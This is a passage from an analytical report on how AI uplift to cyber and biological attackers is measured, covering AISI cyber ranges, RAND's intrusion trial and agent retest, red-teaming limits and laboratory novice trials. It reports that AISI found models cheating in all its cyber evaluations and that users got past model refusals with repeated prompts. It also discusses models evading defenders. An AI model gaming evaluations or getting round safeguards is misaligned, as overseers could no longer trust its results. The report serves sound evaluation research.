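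A token limit is therefore an assumption about how much an attacker can spend. Most serious attackers could afford the sums involved. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

The number of attempts is another such assumption. Zhang asks whether a test should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in 5 tries or once in 100. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, has a 41% chance of at least one success in 5 tries and an over 99.9% chance in 100. A failed try on a range only uses up computing time, but on a real network it may also alert the defenders.

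### Who the attacker is supposed to be

Zhang argues that testers should describe the threat actor before they start, and proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Developers' own descriptions of attackers are much patchier. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve companies as of April 2026. Five companies did not describe the cyberattacker at all. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Magic, a small developer, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Several companies also promised realistic tests, but Zhang points out that nobody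 can check whether a test is realistic for an attacker the company has not described.

Zhang's attributes show that the Zero Energy test represents an odd attacker, who has a beginner's skills and an insider's access. This person needs only a goal, a few hundred dollars and a day or two, but has a version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which the public does not get. Disabling the safeguards is still a sensible way to find out what the model can do.

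That combination may become more common. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and AISI found in July 2026 that the best of these performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps as quickly. If they do, the test's conditions will apply to many more people by the middle of 2027.

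The six attributes all describe the attacker. A test also needs a description of the defender, but cyber ranges usually have no defender.

### Defenders and other missing parts

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated security controls but, as Zorz reports, no security team and no human or AI to respond to an incident. So the results do not show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or cause damage on a live network.

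*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model security testing company Irregular, gives some idea of how a defender might affect a model's results. On Irregular's individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and only 52% in evasion. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved at evasion, the skill that would seem to matter most against an alert defender. A score of 52% on separate challenges does not mean a 52% chance of staying hidden, and later models may be better at evasion.

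Pass rates also treat a stealthy success the same as one that defenders would notice. AISI cautions that models with similar rates can differ in how prone they are to take disruptive actions. A pass may not mean that the model did the intended work, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (covered in "Trials of people using AI for intrusion tasks") calls for evaluations with active defenders. Exercises with live opponents include such defenders (discussed in "Wargames and tabletop exercises").

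The tests also leave out some of the attacker's work. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't test getting in. Zero Energy was meant to begin further out, but a set-up mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in and how much in moving around afterwards.

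According to Zorz, AISI also thinks the models could do better with a person steering them or with better software around them. But AISI did not test how much an attacker would gain from the models' help, so the range results do not measure uplift. An actor may bring malware, stolen information and years of experience that no range run includes, and these could make the model either more useful or unnecessary.

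The ranges end when the model controls the network, so they don't include a false rumour about the break-in, a payment to an accomplice or a person at the gate of a power station. A model could get a perfect score on Zero Energy and the campaign using it could still fail for reasons outside the network.

### Whether autonomy makes the missing human matter less

One could argue that it hardly matters who uses a model if the model can complete an intrusion alone. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

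For unskilled attackers, the reply is largely right. A person who could never have broken into such a network without the model has a baseline close to zero, so nearly all of an autonomous success would be uplift. They would need access to the model, and the real network would have to resemble the range. But they would need no skill of their own, and they could let the model work alone if their help made things worse. AISI describes its result as a floor on what the models can do, and that floor is useful for assessing this group.

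Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in through basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so these cases are better evidence of what models can do against poorly protected systems than against well-protected ones.

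The reply is weaker for skilled actors. A state intelligence service may already be able to break into a network like Zero Energy, in which case the model saves it time and money without giving it a new ability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judging that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An autonomous run cannot measure the saving because it doesn't show how long the service's own staff would have taken.

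Such a test covers only one component of a hybrid campaign, the intrusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", which somebody has to supply. Somebody also has to choose the target and time the intrusion to fit the rest of the campaign. Finishing the intrusion in 15 hours instead of 15 days may change little unless it was the bottleneck.

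Martin also reports that by late September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. As with the flat phishing figures from 2023 and 2024, this could mean that technical skill was not limiting attackers. It could also mean that they were slow to adopt the best models (GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than three weeks), could not get them, or were succeeding without anyone noticing.

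"Hardened" has no agreed meaning. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw the same model succeed every time on a network with many standard protections. These results need not conflict, because the targets differed, but a policy that depends on the word needs to define it.

### What red-teaming can establish

Red-teamers look for ways a model can go wrong. A single success proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen, partly because the result depends on how hard they look. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a thousand. A team that holds 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a team that holds 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The two teams would probably report opposite results for the same model.

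Red-teaming also cannot estimate a causal effect, because it has no comparison group working without the model. Testers are usually far more expert than the attackers they represent, and they pursue the most promising leads instead of behaving as a typical attacker would. Zhang notes that the results depend on who takes part and what resources they have. Anthropic's red-teamers judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could multiply a researcher's effort but could not produce truly novel insights. This helps explain the kind of assistance the model gives, but it doesn't establish how much more the researcher would get done.

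Adding a control group would turn a red-team exercise into a trial, and testers would lose some of their freedom to pursue surprises, which is what makes red-teaming worthwhile. It is better to use red-teaming to decide which possibilities to test in a trial.

Developers and governments often withhold the methods behind these tests because a full account could help an attacker. Zhang accepts this reason but notes that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to verify a test's quality or compare it with others. He compares these tests to the ratings that agencies give companies for their environmental and social records. Ratings from six of these agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies assessed different things. Two secret tests of "cyber risk" could differ just as much without anyone knowing.

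Some of the information readers need is harmless to publish. Zhang recommends stating assumptions about the threat actor in advance, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. A developer could disclose the testers' level of training, hours and tools without revealing any prompts. Outsiders still could not check whether the testers tried the right things. This matters most when a team reports that it found nothing, because readers cannot then tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

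### Why the single model became the unit of testing

Testing usually has to inform a company's decision about whether to release a particular model and with what protections. That decision is especially important for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it after release. A single model is also convenient to study, because testers can give two models the same tasks and compare their scores, whereas no two campaigns are alike.

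Company policies reinforced this choice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers committed to publishing safety policies. Most of these policies consist of rules that require the company to add safeguards or restrict a model's release if its abilities cross a threshold. To apply such a rule, a company needs a test result for each model. Evaluators knew that a model's abilities could change after release. By October 2024, AISI listed new tools linked to a model and new software for building agents among its reasons to test again, though a retest would still measure what the model could do.

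The law also focuses on models and systems. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by their intended use and risk. Lawmakers added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models later in the negotiations, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives detailed guidance on meeting those duties.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. The paper also explains that the Code clarifies how providers should identify and reduce systemic risks from AI agents. A provider that follows the Code therefore has to consider the model both alone and as part of a larger system, where it has tools and some freedom to act.

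But this duty falls on the company that makes the model, while much of the relevant information is held by whoever builds or deploys the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this gap, and that rules centred on separate models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when people deploy agents in real settings. They are writing about agents in general, but the gap is wider still in a hybrid campaign, because the attacker combines the model with malware, propaganda outlets and people on the ground, and has strong reason to hide this from the provider.

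## Trials of people using AI for intrusion tasks

Researchers measure uplift most directly with a human uplift trial, in which they usually assign people at random to work with or without AI. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. Random assignment spreads such differences fairly evenly between the groups if they are large enough, so any gap in results is probably due to the AI.

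The most direct evidence on computer intrusion comes from two studies that RAND, a US research organisation, published a month apart. The first was a trial, and in the second RAND gave the same challenges to newer AI. The results differed sharply.

### The trial of 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that AISI commissioned because little was known about what AI does for attackers below expert level. The 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up an attack.

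Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the estimates of AI's effect on finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant, meaning gaps of that size could easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

That is different from finding that AI had no effect. Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and 15 finish with AI and 8 without. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −2 to 37 points. The result would fit with AI making no difference or with it more than doubling the number who finish.

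The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less reliable. With four groups of 40, the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the difference may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most.

The harder chains give little information about uplift because almost everyone failed them. If nobody in a group of 40 finishes, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean many successful attackers if a large number of people tried.

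Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These estimates were not statistically significant either, and they compare only people who finished, who may differ between the two groups even though assignment was random. Suppose strong participants take four hours without AI and two with it, while weaker ones never finish without AI and take six hours with it. If half of each group is strong, finishers average four hours in both groups, even though AI halved the strong participants' time.

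One way round this is to use a measure that can include people who complete only part of a task. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes a study in which Basque and colleagues had 48 people analyse software with AI's help, then divided each person's score by the time taken.

In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than simply improving their performance on every task. They therefore recommend that AI companies focus on not enabling new attackers, and that defenders prepare for more persistent ones. This kind of help would matter most in a hybrid campaign whose organisers were short of people able to start an intrusion.

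The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the cyber safeguards off, so its results apply to a different kind of attacker. The trial's estimates fit someone using an ordinary commercial chatbot and are probably too low for someone with a modified open-weight model.

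### The retest with agents

For its second study, published in June 2026, RAND gave the challenges to two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for using its models as agents. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the computing for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

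| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Set-up | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with minimal oversight |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison | Randomly assigned group without AI | None |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Solved |

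The retest had no control group, but one was hardly necessary for the harder chains, because chance is a poor explanation for a change from almost no successes in eight hours to success in under an hour.

No novices took part in the retest, so its implications for them are less clear. RAND infers from the simple instructions its own researchers used that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is reasonable, but a researcher who already knows a challenge may notice sooner than a novice that the agent is stuck. RAND accepts that installing the software may daunt some people, but says this is becoming less of a barrier, partly because chatbots can help.

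RAND also saw one model build on progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a finding about what agents can do, but it also means that at least one run did not start from scratch, so its measured time and cost may understate what the whole task requires.

RAND goes further and considers it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The retest supports this only indirectly, because the challenges were practice systems that nobody was defending.

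### Which change mattered

Between the two studies, RAND changed the model, the software around it and the role of the person. RAND tested only two of the eight possible combinations of old and new, one with everything old and one with everything new, so its results can't separate the effects of the three changes. The changes may also have been complements, like stages A and B in the worked example, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the improvement among them. Other studies have varied one thing at a time and give some hints about the separate effects.

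The models improved. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would roughly triple in the eight months between August 2025, RAND's date for the trial's chatbots, and April 2026, its date for the agents' abilities. AISI cautions that such measures predict performance inexactly, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. The model also seems to have mattered in biology. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that 2025 models had often given trial participants wrong advice and that 2026 models did better.

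*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents. Penetration testers break into a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix it. The participants searched a university's live network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses, and the researchers scored the difficulty and seriousness of what they found. GPT-5's score varied with the agent software it ran in. It scored 53.2 in the team's own software, ahead of five of the ten professionals. In two other agent programs, it scored 38.6, ahead of two professionals, and 19.4, ahead of none.

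The same software made almost no difference on short practice tasks, where GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time with it and 45.9% with the program that had done worst on the university network. RAND's chains probably fall between a short task and a university network, so we can't tell from this how much the new software contributed.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the person's contribution from the model's. At a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, 41 of the 95 competitors agreed to use a chat assistant built on Anthropic's models while the researchers recorded what they did. The researchers also tested four agents that used the same models and attempted the same challenges without human help. The best agent came second overall, behind one human team, with about four hours of running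 time and less than $100 of computing.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the limiting factor, because they wrote poor instructions or left out information the model needed. This fits the difference between RAND's two studies, in which success came after the person took a smaller role. But each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge. The contest also had no randomly chosen group without AI, so it can't show whether the assistant helped the people who used it.

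The contest also provides evidence that a good agent program helped a lot only when the model was good enough to use it. With a strong model, the best program scored 4,900 of 7,700 points. With a weak model, it scored 1,100, no more than another program that had done much worse with the strong model.

All three changes probably contributed to RAND's result, but nobody knows how much each one did. Of the untested combinations, the 2025 models in the 2026 software would be the easiest to test because it needs no participants. If the newer model made most of the difference, restricting access to new models might delay the effect. If the software did, models that people can already download might become more useful to attackers without further training.

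### Why these trials are hard to interpret

The problems go well beyond RAND's work. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. They did the interviews in July and August 2025, before the RAND trial began. Most interviewees worked in the United States and only one worked for an AI company, so the paper may not cover problems common inside such companies. Like both RAND studies, the paper has several authors who work at RAND.

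The interviewees worried about realism most directly in cybersecurity. One said that nobody should care about the uplift if the tasks given to stand-in attackers are unrealistic. Trials also have to restrict what participants may try, so failing to find uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule it out on the others. RAND tested three chains out of a great many possible ones. The interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks that experts have judged representative, with scores for the parts of a task as well as the whole. RAND's record of progress within each chain shows why part scores help, since a count of finishers alone wouldn't show the onboarding effect. One interviewee suggested having AI agents try the tasks before people do, as a cheap way to find faults in the design.

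Models can change during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. In a trial lasting from September to January, participants who take part in different months may use different versions, and the result is then an average across those versions. Paskov and colleagues report that developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. This depends on companies' cooperation, and many researchers can't currently see which version they are using.

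The control group can be harder to keep constant than the AI, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If AI raises completion by 18 points, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much, the measured gap shrinks to about 14 points. Interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, blocking websites, lending people restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards to those who admit breaking the rules, so that researchers can exclude their results. Preventing cheating is better than excluding people afterwards, which creates its own bias because those determined enough to cheat may also be those most likely to finish.

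Trials with fair control groups are still hard to compare, because some researchers give those groups only basic internet search and others provide specialist software or human experts. Interviewees wanted agreed baselines for common settings.

Researchers can't recruit hostile intelligence officers or criminal gangs, so they use students and professionals, whose motives are different. This limits external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, settings and outcomes. For example, RAND's onboarding effect may come partly from motivation. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so those who have it may try harder because they expect it to work. The same could happen among real beginners, but it is less likely to matter for a professional intruder, who has already decided to carry on.

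Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete newcomer to show little uplift at first and perhaps to succeed after six months of learning. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern at the university contest. Among people who knew little about security, 64% of those with experience of using AI for it achieved intermediate to high scores, while 85% of those without that experience solved one challenge or none. These groups were small, and experience with AI might be a sign of general ability, but the gap is large. Researchers can measure participants' AI skills before a trial, train participants, or give both groups a similar mix of skill levels.

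The most serious confusion may be between present and future skill. A trial measures how well people use AI now, but a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice. Interviewees asked researchers to say which of the two a result is about. RAND's trial measured present skill, with chatbots in late 2025, and its result was out of date within about a month of publication.

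All trials with people are slow. RAND could rerun its challenges on new agents in hours, but to rerun the trial it would have to recruit another 157 people. Some interviewees therefore favoured studying the gradual release of a new product, when some people get it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. This works well for office workers, because their employers record what they produce, but it would be much harder for attackers, who don't report their results.

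Most remedies also have drawbacks. A long, realistic study gives participants more chances to share tips or access forbidden tools, while a short, closely supervised one is less like real work. Using the same tasks across trials makes them comparable but may lead researchers to study whatever is easiest to measure. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single trial can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

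### What a trial would need to speak about a campaign

The RAND trial covered individuals with limited skill. To be informative about a hybrid campaign, a trial would need experienced teams with their own tools, enough time and an opponent. Some studies include one or two of these.

Experienced people may gain less from AI, or gain something different. Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests and training, compared teams with and without AI in a contest of 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 were human-only. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was 3.2 times across all participants, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. According to Hack The Box, elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster, but the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while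 the best AI team solved 32.

This matches the pattern in RAND's easiest chain, where AI helped weaker participants more than stronger ones. Neither result is firm. The contest did not randomly assign AI to teams, and teams that choose to enter with agents may be better prepared than average. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in how companies train their staff.

Testing teams also makes a trial much more expensive. Researchers have to assign whole teams to AI or no AI, and each team counts as one result. RAND's 157 participants would make about 31 teams of five, or some 15 in each group. If roughly half of the teams succeeded, the measured gap in success rates between the groups would have to exceed about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. Lin and colleagues put a professional's cost at $60 an hour and note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. At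 that rate, thirty teams of five working for two 40-hour weeks would cost $720,000 in wages alone.

Individual results are not a good substitute for team results. In Lin and colleagues' study, most of the weaknesses the professionals discovered were each found by only one or two of them, so a group could have covered far more than any single member. An AI might therefore find weaknesses that one person missed but add nothing to what a good team would find.

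The teams would also need to use their own tools, because a trial that gives every team the same computer measures only what AI adds to that setup. Teams' results would then vary more, so the trial would need more teams, but random assignment would keep the comparison fair.

Eight hours is also short. The professional who scored highest in Lin and colleagues' study had prepared a lot before the official ten hours began. With more time, people might learn to use AI better, or the group without it might catch up. Only a longer trial would show whether either happens. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a beginner who used an AI agent for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants. One person's progress can show what is possible, but not how much of it was due to AI.

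Live defenders are the hardest part of a trial to supply. In Lin and colleagues' study, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. RAND points out that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone leave out. A full trial would therefore need four conditions: AI for attackers only, for defenders only, for both and for neither. If AI helped both sides equally, attackers might do no better than before, even though a test against an undefended network would show a large gain.

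Studies with skilled attackers are feasible. In early 2025, 20 experienced testers each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network in an experiment for IARPA (2025), the US intelligence agencies' research funder. The experiment was designed to study how attackers behave and make decisions, not what AI adds. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre included AI agents in its November 2026 exercise, which provided joint training for cyber and physical operations. Such an exercise could measure uplift only if the organisers compared similar teams with and without the agents.

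As of early December 2026, no public randomised trial appears to have combined AI, experienced teams and live defenders, though a private one may exist. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews, three were unlikely ever to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

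## From advice on a screen to physical work

The participants in RAND's trial could do every task at a desk. A hybrid campaign may also need someone to handle equipment, obtain materials or be in a particular place. AI advice might help little with such work if success depends on skills that people learn only by doing, but it might help a lot if people mostly fail because they have the wrong plan.

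The closest public evidence from controlled studies comes from biology, where researchers worry that AI could help beginners cause harm. In two studies published in February 2026, novices had access to AI models of roughly the same age. AI greatly improved the answers of novices working at a computer, but made no measurable difference to how many novices completed the main laboratory tasks.

### What novices could do at a computer

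*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological work. Some could use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. The eight sets of tasks were all done on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

Ten participants without a scientific background switched between working with and without AI from task to task, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

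Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they also label the interval an odds ratio, which is a different measure. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If 4.16 is an odds ratio, novices with AI had odds of about 0.219, which means they were right about 18% of the time.

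This matches, within rounding, the adjusted accuracy of just over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report for novices with AI. AI therefore made novices about three and a half times as accurate, not 4.16 times. With a baseline of exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracies between about 12% and 27%. The gain is large, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The exception among the eight sets was a long design task, on which people averaged 53% with AI and 58% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the main method, and they suspect that this left people with information to read rather than search for. If so, the paper already contained most of what AI could have added. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so this result is less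 reliable than the others.

The models' safeguards were on, yet about 90% of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some of these people may never have triggered a refusal, and others may not have mentioned one, so the 90% figure is not the rate at which the safeguards failed.

AI also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. When participants said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake in a computer test loses a few marks, but in physical work it can waste materials and days of effort.

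### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested models without a person. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49%, compared with 33% for experts without AI and 25% for novices with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio of the team's result to the better solo result is therefore about 0.5, meaning that novices with AI scored about half as well as the models alone.

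This happened partly because people did not know when to trust the models. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Checking is usually a good habit, but a novice may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets where Zhang and colleagues had scores for both. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer.

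On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, people with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. That is plausible, but a few participants had found some of the test's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. People could also search the web and compare several models, whereas each model alone answered a single prompt.

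These results are a good reason to test people and models separately and together. Evaluators would have underestimated what someone could achieve by copying the model's answers if they had tested only the novices, and missed any gain from working together if they had tested only the models. For written tasks, the higher of the two scores is the better guide to what a determined user could get, because the user can simply accept the model's answers.

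In ordinary laboratory work, a person can't just copy the AI's answer. The AI-only baseline in the Stanford team's formula, *f*(*K*, 0), is zero for a physical task because nothing happens until someone picks up the equipment. A person who misunderstands good advice or follows it clumsily will still fail.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. All had internet access, and half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

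The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The judges did not know who had used AI.

AI did not improve the main outcome, completion of three core tasks, which the researchers had registered in advance. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

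The result is fragile because there were only nine successes in total. Two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later estimated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

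The trial is still evidence against an effect as large as the one measured at the computer. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, a baseline of 6.6% would have risen to about 23%, nearly three and a half times as high, which is above the top of the confidence interval. The small number of successes therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies.

The clearest improvement was in cell culture (growing living cells and keeping them healthy), where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result just missed the usual 5% threshold.

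Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant gap. This result calls for caution because excluding people for poor attendance can upset the balance that random assignment creates, and because the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the greater chance of a significant result by luck. But people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, so a modest benefit seems likely.

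People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through to the end. The pattern does resemble the onboarding effect in RAND's trial, where AI helped novices most with the first questions. Active Site ran the trial that tracked these steps, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the overall results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

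*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It uses the 4.16 figure without explaining that it is an odds ratio. The comparable figure for cell culture is an odds ratio of about 1.8, although the ratio of success rates was 1.25. Comparing odds ratios makes the gap smaller, but it is still large. The studies also used different people and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between digital and physical work.

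### Hands, sample size or old models

People disagree about why AI helped so little in the laboratory. One explanation is that physical skill is the bottleneck. Biologists call know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words "tacit knowledge". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Participants with AI found it less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

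Other results suggest that beginners can pick up some of this know-how quickly. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that security specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The cell culture result supports this argument, but over 90% of each group failed to complete the core tasks.

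The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, separates failures caused by bad advice from those caused by poor handiwork in one of these tasks. Before the hands-on work, participants had to make some choices they could work out entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who got this far requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on work appeared to have stopped the others.

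Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. Counting only these people, the success rate for the hands-on work was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

If the other 31 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 60 would have finished instead of 12, even with no improvement in manual skill. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly might also have done worse at the hands-on work, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Even among the 29 with a workable plan, 17 failed. Both the plan and the hands-on work limited success, and improving either would have made improving the other more valuable.

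Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. These findings are the best evidence that the trial's result is out of date. But better advice does not necessarily mean a higher success rate in the laboratory, and no public trial appears to have measured that rate with 2026 models.

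AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is more positive. It states that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. The link in AISI's studies could reflect persistence, since people who keep trying also ask more questions. The report gives no success rates for this laboratory work and no comparison with a group without AI, so it shows that novices can succeed with AI but not how much the AI contributed.

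In AISI's study, the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Zhang and colleagues found a similar odds ratio. Both studies found that AI helps greatly with written work, but neither gives a comparable figure for carrying out the work.

All three explanations are probably partly true. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, a lack of physical skill stopped many people, and the models gave bad advice on points that newer models would often get right. How much each contributed is unknown.

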